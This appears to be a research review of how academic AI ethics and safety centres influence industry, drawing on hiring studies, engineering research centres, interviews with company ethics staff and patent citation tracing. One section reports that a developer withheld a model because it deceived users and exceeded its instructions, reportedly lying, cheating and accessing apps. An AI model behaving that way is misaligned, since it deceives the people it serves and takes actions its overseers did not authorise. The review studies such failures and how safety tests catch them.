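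In Italy, academics need a national qualification in a discipline before a university can appoint them as associate or full professor. Fini, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative*, analysed 55,497 applications from the 2012 round, each judged by a panel of five professors. They measured how well candidates fitted the discipline by the share of each candidate's papers that had appeared in journals where the discipline's senior professors published.

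Fini and colleagues found that the penalty for multidisciplinary candidates was largest for those with the strongest publication records. It was larger still in small, distinctive disciplines and where the panel's members were typical of their field. Doubts about ability alone would not explain this, because a strong record should have reassured panels. Fini and colleagues conclude that professors were protecting their discipline from newcomers with the standing to change it. In a separate study, *An assessment of the first "scientific accreditation" for university appointments in Italy* (2018), the reason panels gave most often for refusing candidates with top-10% publication scores was an incomplete fit with the field, which is consistent with this account.

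A less sinister explanation is possible. Fini's team measured the strength of a record by adding up the impact factors of the journals, which are higher in some fields than in others. The measure may therefore have rated a record with many publications outside the discipline more highly than the panel did. Still, an AI ethicist who applies to a philosophy department with a long list of computing papers would face the same difficulty under either explanation.

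Journals are less hostile to interdisciplinary work, at least in the physical sciences. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, in *Topic and Knowledge-Base Interdisciplinarity in Manuscripts Submitted to Physical Science Journals*, studied 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals, with unusual access to rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They measured the range of fields in a paper's topic separately from the range in its references. A one-standard-deviation increase in the range of fields in the references was associated with a chance of acceptance 0.9 percentage points higher, while the same increase for the topic was associated with a chance 1.2 points lower. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary favoured both kinds of breadth, and single-discipline journals disfavoured both. So a paper that uses legal scholarship to solve a machine-learning problem should be more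 likely to be accepted than a paper about both law and machine learning, unless the second goes to an interdisciplinary journal.

The same piece of work may receive a different score depending on who judges it. *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?*, a study of Britain's national assessment of university research, suggests that some subject panels gave the same interdisciplinary article higher scores than other panels did. Its estimates rest on untested assumptions, as the paper states.

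### AI ethics and safety

There is less evidence from AI safety and ethics specifically. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in the field and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments on how users respond to a model. Respondents rated obstacles to this research from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Harm to their careers averaged 0.93 and difficulty in publishing 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding.

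Taken at face value, the responses suggest that career incentives hold few of these researchers back. But lack of time is partly a career problem. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, and described a colleague who wanted to go back to benchmarks because a few months' work on one produces a good result. Another lost a grant and could not run a study of people that would have cost $300,000. Researchers who need several papers before a contract ends therefore have a reason to choose computational work. Bo's team also recruited largely through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so people who had already given up on the field were unlikely to answer.

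The more striking cases come only from interviews. A doctoral student whose adviser wanted higher benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while keeping the thesis recognisable as AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". Two accounts from volunteers cannot show how common the problem is.

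The closest evidence on the computing conferences where much AI work appears comes from software engineering. In the survey behind *Not real or too soft?* (2025), researchers reported that reviewers had called their interdisciplinary papers out of scope or had lacked the expertise to judge them. They advised others to keep a narrow focus and let the author from the venue's own field take the lead. A few suggested becoming an established researcher first. These are authors' accounts of their own reviews, and authors seldom consider a rejection fair. AI ethics also has its own conferences, including FAccT and AIES, which may accept papers that a general conference would reject. Neither survey shows whether hiring committees give papers at these conferences the same weight.

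Short contracts probably harm work with companies most, though this is an inference. One of Bo's interviewees said that studies in real workplaces depend on partnerships and might take ten times as long as other studies. A two-year contract can expire before an engineer and a researcher have learned to trust each other. Turnover also breaks up the repeated collaborations that reduced the loss of papers in Leahey and colleagues' study. If two collaborators each have a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both are still there after two years is about 66%. At 25% a year, it falls to 32%.

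Company salaries raise the yearly chance that a researcher leaves. Leading AI developers can usually pay far more than a university, and crossing disciplines may make the university's offer worse. In a preliminary analysis, Fontana and colleagues found that Florida researchers who cited more disciplines earned lower wages, although they won more grants. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show what a company would have paid the same people. None of these career studies records how many staff leave centres for developers, or what they do when they arrive. When someone makes that move, the centre loses a colleague and a working relationship, but its methods may also spread to the company, which a centre would miss if it judged itself only by how many staff it kept.

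### Testing the remedies

In a joint appointment, two departments, or a department and a centre, share a professor. Leahey and colleagues cite earlier research at Stanford in which faculty who took joint appointments became less productive. That finding is about output, whereas an AI centre might want joint posts for their influence on companies. A joint post may also mean a researcher has to satisfy two committees instead of one.

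Leahey proposes hiring interdisciplinary researchers in groups, informing promotion committees about the extra demands of such work, and giving researchers more time, for example by reducing their teaching. These proposals are reasonable given her findings, but she does not test them.

These studies also don't directly test the effect of giving researchers credit for tools and policy work. The Italian results suggest it could fail, because a panel that turns away strong candidates for being outside the discipline would still see them as outsiders if their CVs included a widely used safety test. Changing who sits on the panel may be more effective, since panels with less typical members imposed a smaller penalty. A university could try this cheaply by adding a regulator or an engineer to a committee and comparing its decisions with those of an ordinary one.

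Centres could also recruit people who already have tenure. They can withstand the slow start, and Berkes and colleagues found that specialists do broaden their work with age. Researchers who broaden late may be worse at interdisciplinary work, though in biomedicine the difference was small. Among researchers who had started out interdisciplinary, papers with all their references outside their main discipline were 12.5 percentage points less likely to be in the least-cited quarter than papers with none. Among those who had started out as specialists, the gap was 11.1 points. But a centre staffed by established professors would train fewer of the young people who later join developers.

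Long-term posts for research engineers, who build and maintain the software that research depends on, would not require a tenure committee's approval. No study reviewed here evaluates such posts. The best evidence for them is the finding that lasting collaborations reduce the drawbacks of interdisciplinary work, but that finding is about co-authors, and much of an engineer's work for a developer never becomes a paper.

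## Surveys and interviews: what companies take from outside research

The most direct way to find out what companies take from a research centre is to ask their employees. The best-studied case comes from engineering, where the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has since 1985 funded university centres in which academics and companies work on the same problems. Researchers have also interviewed staff at AI companies, but mostly about their own employers' ethics work and only in passing about outside research.

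### The Engineering Research Centers

The NSF started the Engineering Research Centers when American carmakers and electronics firms were losing ground to Japanese competitors. According to the ERC Association's *Industrial Collaboration and Advancing Technology*, part of the programme's own history, the aim was to reconnect academic engineers with industry after decades of drifting apart. Each centre had to choose a problem that mattered to companies, bring company engineers into the work and train students who understood how industry operates. NSF staff also insisted on fundamental research because they did not want the centres to become "job shops" for industry.

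The NSF gave each centre $2 million to $3 million a year. It already ran a programme of smaller cooperative research centres, which worked on narrower problems that companies needed to solve soon. It limited its contribution to those centres to $100,000 to $200,000 so that the companies' money and opinions would dominate.

Feller, Ailes and Roessner (2002), in *Impacts of research universities on technological innovation in industry*, surveyed and interviewed 355 firms that belonged to 18 of the Engineering Research Centers. The firms had joined mainly to get knowledge early, and much less to get specific products, so a count of products would miss most of what they wanted. The same is probably true of AI, where a developer may gain more from hearing early that a certain kind of model tends to mislead its users than from any finished tool. But that kind of benefit leaves little evidence,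 and a year later the developer's own staff may not remember where they learned about the problem.

Most members did not rely heavily on outside research either. According to the ERC Association, US government auditors found that about 78% of firms in the early centres spent a tenth or less of their research budgets outside the company, and only 5% spent more than half.

Feller and his co-authors also found that the centres came under pressure to do shorter-term work once the public money ended, which it usually did after about ten years. The arithmetic makes this easy to understand. Suppose a centre gets $2.5 million a year from the government and $1 million from companies. When the grant stops, the companies go from paying 29% of the budget to paying all of it, unless the centre finds another donor. A company that pays a yearly fee has to justify it to its own managers, and a result it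 can use next year is easier to justify than one it might use in eight. An AI centre in this position might stop asking whether a kind of product should exist and start testing the next release. That could still be useful, but it is also work that a developer could do for itself. (Whether company money also changes a centre's findings is a separate matter, for the evidence on funding.)

Later accounts of the centres' products are more impressive, although the programme chose the examples. The clearest case in the ERC Association's *Impacts on Engineering Research and Technology* is a University of Michigan centre that worked on factory systems manufacturers can quickly rearrange. Companies put its inspection machines on 69 production lines in 15 factories, including Ford, General Motors and Boeing plants. Another centre, at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the factory floor with General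 Motors, which wanted to develop parts such as lights and plastic trim in 30 to 40 weeks instead of 60 to 70. The researchers found a way to make the tools for these parts by spraying metal, at roughly a tenth of the usual cost.

General Motors had asked for help with this problem, and without the centre it would presumably have looked for another answer. So the centre influenced which method the company got, and perhaps how soon.

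A weather-radar centre led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst is a better model for an AI centre because it put social scientists alongside engineers and atmospheric scientists. The national radars miss much of what happens near the ground, so the team built a test network of four small radars in south-western Oklahoma that could focus on the worst weather. The social scientists studied what forecasters and emergency managers needed, and the software took those users' priorities into account when aiming the radars. When a tornado struck the town of Newcastle in 2011, local officials could time the closing of the public shelter to the last minute.

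This is close to what ethics centres hope for, since research by non-engineers changed how a machine behaved. But the centre owned the machine, whereas an AI centre would usually have to persuade a developer to make the equivalent change to the developer's own product.

Firms also gained people and ideas, which are harder to count. The programme's managers counted students as well as industry among its customers. Economists who estimated the monetary value of five centres' effects included the savings of local firms that had hired the graduates. Their totals varied widely, mostly because some centres and companies could supply far more data than others. They did not settle how to document changes in companies' research plans, which matters because knowledge a firm acquires early should affect its plans before its products.

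All of this evidence is somewhat biased in the centres' favour. The NSF closed or reorganised failing centres early, so only the survivors lasted long enough to be evaluated. The firms in the survey had chosen to join, and managers who approved a membership fee are unlikely to say the money was wasted.

### Ethics staff in AI companies

Members of an engineering centre pay because they want its results. Research on ethics and safety often gives a company a reason to delay a product or remove a feature, so people who bring it in can expect a less favourable response.

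Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle fairness, transparency, safety and similar concerns. In the earlier studies, staff who tested for bias usually did so on their own initiative or after a public incident. Since 2023, more studies have described dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests, standard documentation and mandatory checks. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become more important. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which sells AI products and publishes its own fairness toolkit, but their review does not seem lenient towards the industry.

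Three sets of interviews give more detail. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, of whom 21 had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. The other four worked in machine learning without that focus. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023, mostly engineers and product managers who worked on AI ethics. The most recent interviews, summarised in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), were with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations, but the university did not say how many it interviewed.

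Ethics staff often saw a product only when it was nearly finished. Interviewees told Ali's team that product teams came to them after training a model and shortly before launch, when acting on even a sensible suggestion meant rushing. One scientist in the later study learned that release was three months away and that it did not matter what they found. Lateness also limits which fixes teams will consider. One engineer had learned to suggest fixes that a team could apply at the end, because there was little point in recommending that it collect new data. Much academic work on bias recommends collecting new data, and that advice would reach this engineer's colleagues too late even if they all agreed with it.

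Companies also wanted numbers. They judged product teams on measures such as revenue or monthly users, and product managers feared that ethics work would make these worse. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company said his job was to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw proof that strong. Engineers who tried a fairness toolkit wanted to know whether to aim for a score of 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

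An outside centre could help here by publishing a threshold, like the five-point gap in the invented case of the hiring software, that the person inside the company can show an engineer. The centre's philosophers may find the threshold crude, and the company may stop discussing the issue once its software passes, but without a threshold it may never discuss the issue at all.

Frequent reorganisations also caused trouble. The same intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships, and each reorganisation broke some of them. An outside researcher with a single contact at a company is in a worse position, because that contact may move to another team during the study.

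Ethics staff most lacked authority. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that no vice-president would delay somebody else's launch over an ethical issue. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias. Ahlawat and colleagues found that their participants had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixing a problem may mean giving up a feature, while measuring it doesn't interfere with anyone's work. One team got a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but could not make anyone act on the result. If this is true across the industry, a centre's tests will spread more easily than its remedies, and a count of companies that use a test will overstate how many products have changed.

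The Manchester engineers could readily name problems, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and had safeguards in mind, but felt unable to put them in place. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Their interviews took place about three years after the other two sets and included industries such as finance and chip-making, so the problem probably persists and extends beyond large technology firms.

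### Why research from outside goes unused

Seven of Ahlawat's 26 participants, spread across several companies, regarded much of the academic literature on fairness, toxicity and explainability as inapplicable to their work. One reason was that many methods for reducing bias assume that a company knows its users' race or sex, which it often doesn't. Some teams used language, region or postcode as a proxy. At one social media company, the ethics team measured how unequally the platform treated individual users, hoping that reducing this inequality would also reduce inequality between groups. A researcher who had asked at the start what data the company held could have designed a method that worked with it.

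Companies use software from outside research more than they use papers. Before 2022, according to Deng and colleagues, company staff had seldom heard of the free toolkits for testing fairness or explaining a model's outputs. Since 2023 many have used them and adapted them to their own products. But several of the best-known toolkits come from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which means much of this research passes from one company to another. Frameworks from public bodies have also spread, including the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

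Companies do not always use tools from outside research well. Some data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious results. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit and picked some to justify the model they already had. In such cases outside research has arguably made things worse, because the product is no fairer but now comes with evidence that seems to show it is. More than 120 of the studies in the review found that staff responsible for this work lacked the training to do it properly.

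Outsiders who examine a company's systems directly face a similar problem. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure includes anyone who has had even one recommendation rejected, but it does suggest that rejection is normal.

There is also some mutual distrust. One expert Bo and colleagues interviewed thought that companies doing risky research should behave more like academics. Another suspected that people in AI safety look down on work from traditional universities. A university safety centre could face both prejudices.

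### What helped

Ethics staff had good experiences when a product team consulted them while it was still deciding what to build. They also did better when they made their case in the company's own terms. One almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Some found out who had the most influence in a team and made sure that person was in the room. Others built automated tools that engineers could use with hardly any effort.

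The law had more influence. One participant in Ahlawat's study said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. Crises had a similar effect for a while, because a company in the news would let its ethics team make changes it had previously resisted, and some of those changes outlasted the crisis.

Formal procedures made ethics staff less reliant on winning people over. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes a few companies where product teams had to complete an assessment at the start of development, a committee reviewed any sensitive use, and ethics staff stayed with risky products from start to finish. (Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, is an interdisciplinary centre and helped to fund Ali's study.) Ali favours this approach but warns that teams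 may tick the easy boxes and avoid the hard questions. At one company in Ahlawat's study, the review was voluntary at first and became compulsory, with senior managers' support, after the ethics team had spent some time chasing people to take part.

These methods help some concerns much more than others. One product manager told Ahlawat's team that if a problem carries no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there is virtually no way to get the work done. Concerns about small groups of users were also hard to address, because they hardly affect a company's main figures. Some objections cannot be presented as ways to improve a product. *It's about power* (2023) asked software engineers on five continents what worried them, without giving them a list of principles to choose from, and military uses were among the answers. A centre that studied whether a company should sell to an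 army would find few allies on a product team, however good its research.

### The person inside

Taken together, the interviews suggest that outside research needs somebody inside the company who can turn it into a measure colleagues already care about and who has the power to act on the result. With the fairness test for hiring software, for example, an employee has to run the test on the company's own data and add the score to the figures managers see each week. The company also needs a rule that a failing product does not ship, because otherwise managers can see the failing score and still release the product.

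The Engineering Research Centers tried to provide such people from the start. The University of California, Santa Barbara, planned for a company to choose a project with the faculty, assign one of its engineers to work on it at the centre, and then put the result into practice itself. Purdue University required each member company to send a technical representative to take part in the centre's daily work. These engineers could take the results back to their companies because their employers had sent them to do so. AI ethics centres rarely have a comparable arrangement, and the staff who might fill this role told interviewers that they lacked authority.

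*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports a recent experiment that comes closer. Its first author was both a researcher and the AI governance officer of the company under study. Eight employees took part in a workshop, and the company's leaders set aside time for it and supported putting its results into practice. Because employees might be guarded with a colleague who checks their use of AI, an external researcher helped run the workshop and took independent notes. The company could review the manuscript only for confidential information. However, a centre cannot count on finding leaders who are willing from the start, as these evidently were.

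The interviews also give some reason to doubt that centres will influence companies through their students. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the Manchester research, argues that more training for individual engineers will not make the difference, because the obstacles lie in how companies organise and reward their work. She may be overstating this, since her interviewees already understood the problems and her interviews don't cover companies where nobody does. But a graduate with good habits and no authority who joins a developer will probably face the same obstacles.

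In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig found that jobs focused on ethics, such as AI ethicist or algorithm auditor, fell from 58% of "responsible tech" positions in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance jobs came to dominate. These are shares, so they do not show how much of the change came from lost ethics jobs and how much from growth in compliance. Either way, a centre looking for a partner in a company is now more likely to find someone whose job is to satisfy a regulator. That person may have more power than the ethicist had, but less reason to care about a finding that no law covers. Some of Ahlawat's participants had already complained that legal work was crowding out everything else.

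### What self-report cannot establish

Interviews are much better at showing how a decision feels to the people near it than what caused it. When Ahlawat and colleagues asked how product teams reached their final decisions, 12 of the 26 participants had little insight into the process. If ethics staff cannot tell whether their own work changed a product, they are unlikely to know whether a university's paper did.

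Product teams, who do make those decisions, are mostly missing from these studies. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are very weak evidence, but their replies hint that ethics staff may have even less influence than they think. Ahlawat's team left out legal and policy staff, as well as researchers who have no contact with products. That made sense for a study of product work, but these are the people most likely to read outside research, so the interviews may have missed where it enters companies.

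Interview results also depend on who agrees to talk. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk, but the companies with the strictest lawyers may also have the most to hide. Recruitment may also exaggerate the progress since 2023. Researchers often find participants by searching for job titles such as "responsible AI", so once companies create those titles, studies will report more formal roles and procedures.

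The main problem with surveys and interviews is that no respondent has seen what would have happened without the research, and asking more people would not solve it. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. As a modest improvement, Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies record how often they release a new version of a product that has failed a bias measure. This log would at least show whether a measure ever stops a release. If it also recorded where each measure came from, outsiders could begin to see which centres' work had any effect.

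### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions.

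So a company's own tests can stop a release, even about a month before launch. This contradicts the bleakest reading of the interviews, in which the launch date always takes priority. It also fits the mechanism suggested in the interviews, since OpenAI had a standard, results that fell short of it and a senior employee whose job was to care about the shortfall.

But it was a favourable case, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the main planned improvement was in handling tasks without human help, where such faults would do the most damage. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it had a new flagship to sell in the meantime. A model that was slightly unfair to a small group of users would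 have been a harder test of the company's resolve. Outsiders also don't know how often companies have released models that fell short, because companies have little reason to announce it.

The decision is even weaker evidence of influence from outside work. Jain explained how the model behaved but not where the tests came from. OpenAI's staff may have devised them alone, adapted them from published research, or set a stricter standard because they feared regulators or bad publicity. As with the hiring software, a citation to an outside centre would explain only the choice of test. The case for a centre's influence would be much stronger if, before September, OpenAI had made the centre's test a condition of release and had no plans for a similar one, and GPT-6.1 Astra had then failed it.

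## Tracing research into patents, code, company documents and law

A patent cites earlier work, a software project may link to the paper behind it, and a government report may list its references. Researchers can follow these references back to their sources, a method called citation tracing. It works for thousands of papers at once and doesn't depend on company staff remembering where an idea came from. But it loses most of the context, because a reference rarely shows why someone listed the paper.

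### How a trace works

Researchers first choose the papers to follow, usually by searching titles and abstracts for keywords or by training software to recognise the field. They then look for those papers in the references of other documents, such as patents. Patents cite papers in inconsistent formats, so the matching software has to allow for small differences in titles and names without confusing two similar papers. Finally, researchers compare the result with a baseline, the share of other papers that turn up in the same documents.

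The baseline is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose a centre has published 200 papers and patents cite ten of them. If patents cite 2% of papers of the same age in the same field, the centre could have expected four cited papers, so ten is a good result. If patents cite 8%, it could have expected 16, so ten is a poor one. Age matters because older papers have had longer to be cited, and field matters because inventors have more use for a new algorithm than for an essay on consent.

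Even with a good baseline, a citation is fair evidence that somebody connected with the document knew of the paper, but weak evidence that the paper changed a decision. An inventor may cite a paper to show how the invention differs from it, and a patent examiner may add a paper that the inventor never read. Officials may settle a policy and look for supporting research afterwards. A lack of citations is also weak evidence that research had no influence, especially if the research advises leaving something out. An engineer who picks up an idea in conversation has nothing to cite, and a company that drops a feature because a centre criticised it will not patent that feature.

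### Responsible AI papers in patents and code

*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) traces research on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability into US patents and public software. All three researchers worked at Nokia Bell Labs, a company laboratory.

Researchers gathered papers from leading journals and conferences in six areas of computer science and added 950 from the responsible AI conferences FAccT and AIES. They also added 57,754 papers that had software listed on Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to code. Limiting the collection to 2015–2022 and removing surveys and similar work left 174,705 papers. Software scored how closely each abstract resembled 25 keywords, such as "fairness" and "carbon footprint", and the team kept the closest 1%, or 1,747 papers. They compared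 the titles and authors of these papers with the references in patents, and checked which papers had a link to a code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
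| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

Most of the papers cited in patents were well known. The 40 privacy papers among them had received nearly half of all academic citations to the privacy papers, and the 27 fairness papers had received a quarter of those to the fairness papers. Inventors may have cited these papers because they were well known, or the papers may have become well known because they were useful. The counts are also small enough for one misclassified paper to matter. One of the nine sustainability papers, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, is about the cost of maintaining software, not the environment.

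Septiandri and colleagues conclude that responsible AI research lags behind other parts of AI, reporting that about 16.9% of papers in computer vision and 18.7% in language processing went into patents or code. But in their own table, 894 of the 1,747 responsible AI papers reached a patent or a repository, counting the 63 that reached both only once. That is 51%, about three times the share in the other two fields. The conclusion would make sense if 16.9% and 18.7% referred to patents alone, because the 5.6% of responsible AI papers that reached patents is about a third of either figure. The paper gives no separate patent figures for those fields, however, so the comparison cannot support a conclusion in either direction.

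The 49% figure for code is also higher than it would be for responsible AI papers in general, because nearly a quarter of the initial pool was included for having code. Much of that code is probably the authors' own. The median paper had one linked repository, and Septiandri and colleagues describe repositories as a sign of what authors intend, since authors often create them to show that their work has practical value. A student who uploads the program behind her own paper therefore counts as much as a company that builds the method into a product.

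The same doubt applies to the speed of the process. The team found that papers took about a year to reach a repository, but they measured the time to the first "star" or "fork" on GitHub. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, and a fork is a copy that someone may or may not change. Counting repositories that belong to other people, or company products that run the code, would be more informative.

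For patents, the reported delay is more than eight years on average. The team estimated it with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to work out how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. The estimated share of papers that patents have not yet cited by age *t* is

*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

where *d*ᵢ is the number of papers that get their first patent citation at age *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number still uncited and under observation at that age, and the product runs over all ages up to *t*. Suppose that patents cite two of 100 papers within a year. Another 50 are too recent to follow any longer, and patents cite three of the remaining 48 in the second year. The share still uncited is then 0.98 × 45/48, or about 92%. The method puts the cited share at 8%, whereas a simple count would give 5%.

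This is a sensible way to treat recent papers, but it cannot measure a delay longer than the study. The papers date from 2015 to 2022, and patents had cited only one in 18 of them by the end of the study, so an average delay of eight years is a guess about what would have happened later. Part of the delay is the time the US patent office takes to grant a patent, typically 24 to 30 months. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford opened in 2021, too late to have had much chance of appearing in these figures.

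Safety centres barely appear in them, for a different reason. The team dropped "safety", "security" and "robustness" from its keywords because papers throughout AI use these words loosely. This was reasonable, but it means a paper on keeping control of an AI system would have entered the set only if its abstract also resembled one on a topic such as accountability. The set consists of computer science papers, so it also leaves out most of what a centre's philosophers and lawyers write.

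Septiandri and colleagues found that responsible AI papers that reached patents or code mostly cited unusual pairs of journals and conferences. They judged this by comparing how often each pair was cited together with how often it would have been if the references were shuffled at random, repeating the shuffle 1,000 times. The exceptions were privacy papers in patents and sustainability papers in code, which could be more conventional. But they did not report the same score for responsible AI papers that reached neither, so unusual combinations may simply be normal in this field. Their examples of unusual pairs include a machine-learning conference with a computer security one, and those two disciplines are much closer to each other than machine learning is to moral philosophy.

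The study ranks universities and companies, but not centres. Patents cited five papers from Cornell, four from Google, three each from Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and only two from Carnegie Mellon, which had published the most responsible AI papers of any institution. These numbers are so small that one more cited paper could change the ranking.

### What companies cite in their patents

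In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024, revised January 2026), Ahmed, Das and colleagues asked a similar question on a larger scale. They identified 1,771 companies with at least one US patent in AI and collected the 679,919 papers their staff published between 2010 and 2022, along with about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading American universities. They used software to sort the papers into responsible AI, conventional AI and everything else, and its labels agreed with the team's on 92.4% of the 500 papers they checked by hand. The team then matched the papers against a database of 32.7 million citations from US patents to research papers.

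| Papers cited at least once | Responsible AI | Conventional AI | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company papers, in any US patent | 88 | 7,532 | 26,970 |
| University papers, in any US patent | 396 | 15,236 | 140,508 |
| Company papers, in AI patents to 2018 | 3 | 1,438 | 908 |
| University papers, in AI patents to 2018 | 17 | 1,949 | 2,541 |

The gap between 88 and 7,532 concerns the companies' own research. It shows that inventors rarely cite what company staff write about responsible AI, but it isn't direct evidence about centres. The university figure of 396 is more relevant, but it combines the work of centres with that of ordinary departments. It also covers only American universities, so it leaves out Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute.

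Most of the gap probably reflects the size of the field. Charts by Ahmed and colleagues include a reference line at 2.5 responsible AI papers for every 100 conventional ones. If universities published in that ratio, and patents cited both kinds equally often, we would expect about 381 responsible AI papers alongside the 15,236 conventional ones. There were 396. This calculation is rough because the line is not a measured average. Citation rates also look similar. The software classed 10,408 papers by university authors alone as responsible AI, and patents had cited at most about 4% of them, compared with about 3% of all the universities' papers. On this evidence, inventors do not seem to avoid academic work on responsible AI. They cite few such papers because there are few, and because patents cite few papers of any kind.

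For companies, the same calculation with the 2.5% line gives about 188 papers, more than twice the actual 88. But responsible AI made up a smaller share of companies' AI research than of universities', so this shortfall, too, is partly due to a shortage of papers.

The last two rows of the table mean very little because the set of AI patents ends in 2018, the year of the first FAccT conference, and most of the field's papers came later. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that research takes time to reach products, but point out that some AI patents cite recent work on other subjects.

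IBM, Microsoft and Google cited responsible AI papers most often, and were also among the companies that published the most. Ahmed and colleagues explain this by "absorptive capacity", the idea that a company has to do some of its own research to recognise and use other people's. This fits the interview evidence that outside research needs somebody inside the company to take it up. It also suggests that a company with responsible AI researchers is a better first contact for a centre than one without. However, large companies file more patents on everything, and company patents tend to cite the company's own papers, so the pattern might appear even if absorptive capacity played no part.

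Few companies have such researchers. Of the 519 companies in the sample that published any AI research, 34.5% had published at least one paper on responsible AI. Ahmed (2024), in a summary of the first version under the same title, put the share at 11.2%, or about 58 companies instead of 179, most likely because of a stricter test of involvement.

One IBM patent on a method for detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites several responsible AI papers, including one from AIES on the ethics of dialogue systems. That paper's subject is clearly related to the invention, but the citation does not show why IBM built the detector.

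Much of what companies do about ethics also does not appear in patents. Ahmed and colleagues mention IBM's free fairness toolkit, which has more than 70 measures, and the ethics office at the software company Salesforce. They add that some research is not suited to patenting, and that companies may use research without publishing anything about it. A centre that persuaded a company to consult its users earlier would have changed how the company works without creating anything patentable.

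The team also looked for signs that company and university researchers influence each other. At three responsible AI conferences, papers by company staff covered four of ten topics in 2018 and seven by 2022, while university papers went from eight topics to all ten. Companies typically took up a topic after universities had. Company researchers may be learning from academics, which would give academic work an indirect path into products. However, companies wrote far fewer of the papers, so they would have covered fewer topics and reached each one later even if they had chosen topics at random.

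### Safety frameworks and benchmarks

A developer may publish several system cards, which report a model's tests and safeguards, in the time it takes to obtain one patent. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. Outside influence should therefore appear in these documents sooner than in patents, but no study reviewed here has counted the outside tests and methods named in them.

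The closest study assesses what companies promise in their frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published these frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team worked at SaferAI and based its criteria on an earlier proposal whose lead author also took part in the scoring, so a low score means that a framework departs from one view of good practice.

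For tracing a centre's influence, the wording of companies' frameworks matters more than the scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rest on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Outsiders could trace a centre's influence on a release decision if a framework made the centre's test a condition of release, but a promise only to weigh the evidence gives the test no definite role, even if staff run it every week.

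Revisions to companies' commitments are also hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs, and that outsiders could not tell sensible adjustment from backsliding without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Such a log, like the release log that Ahlawat and colleagues suggest, would also help anyone trace a centre's influence.

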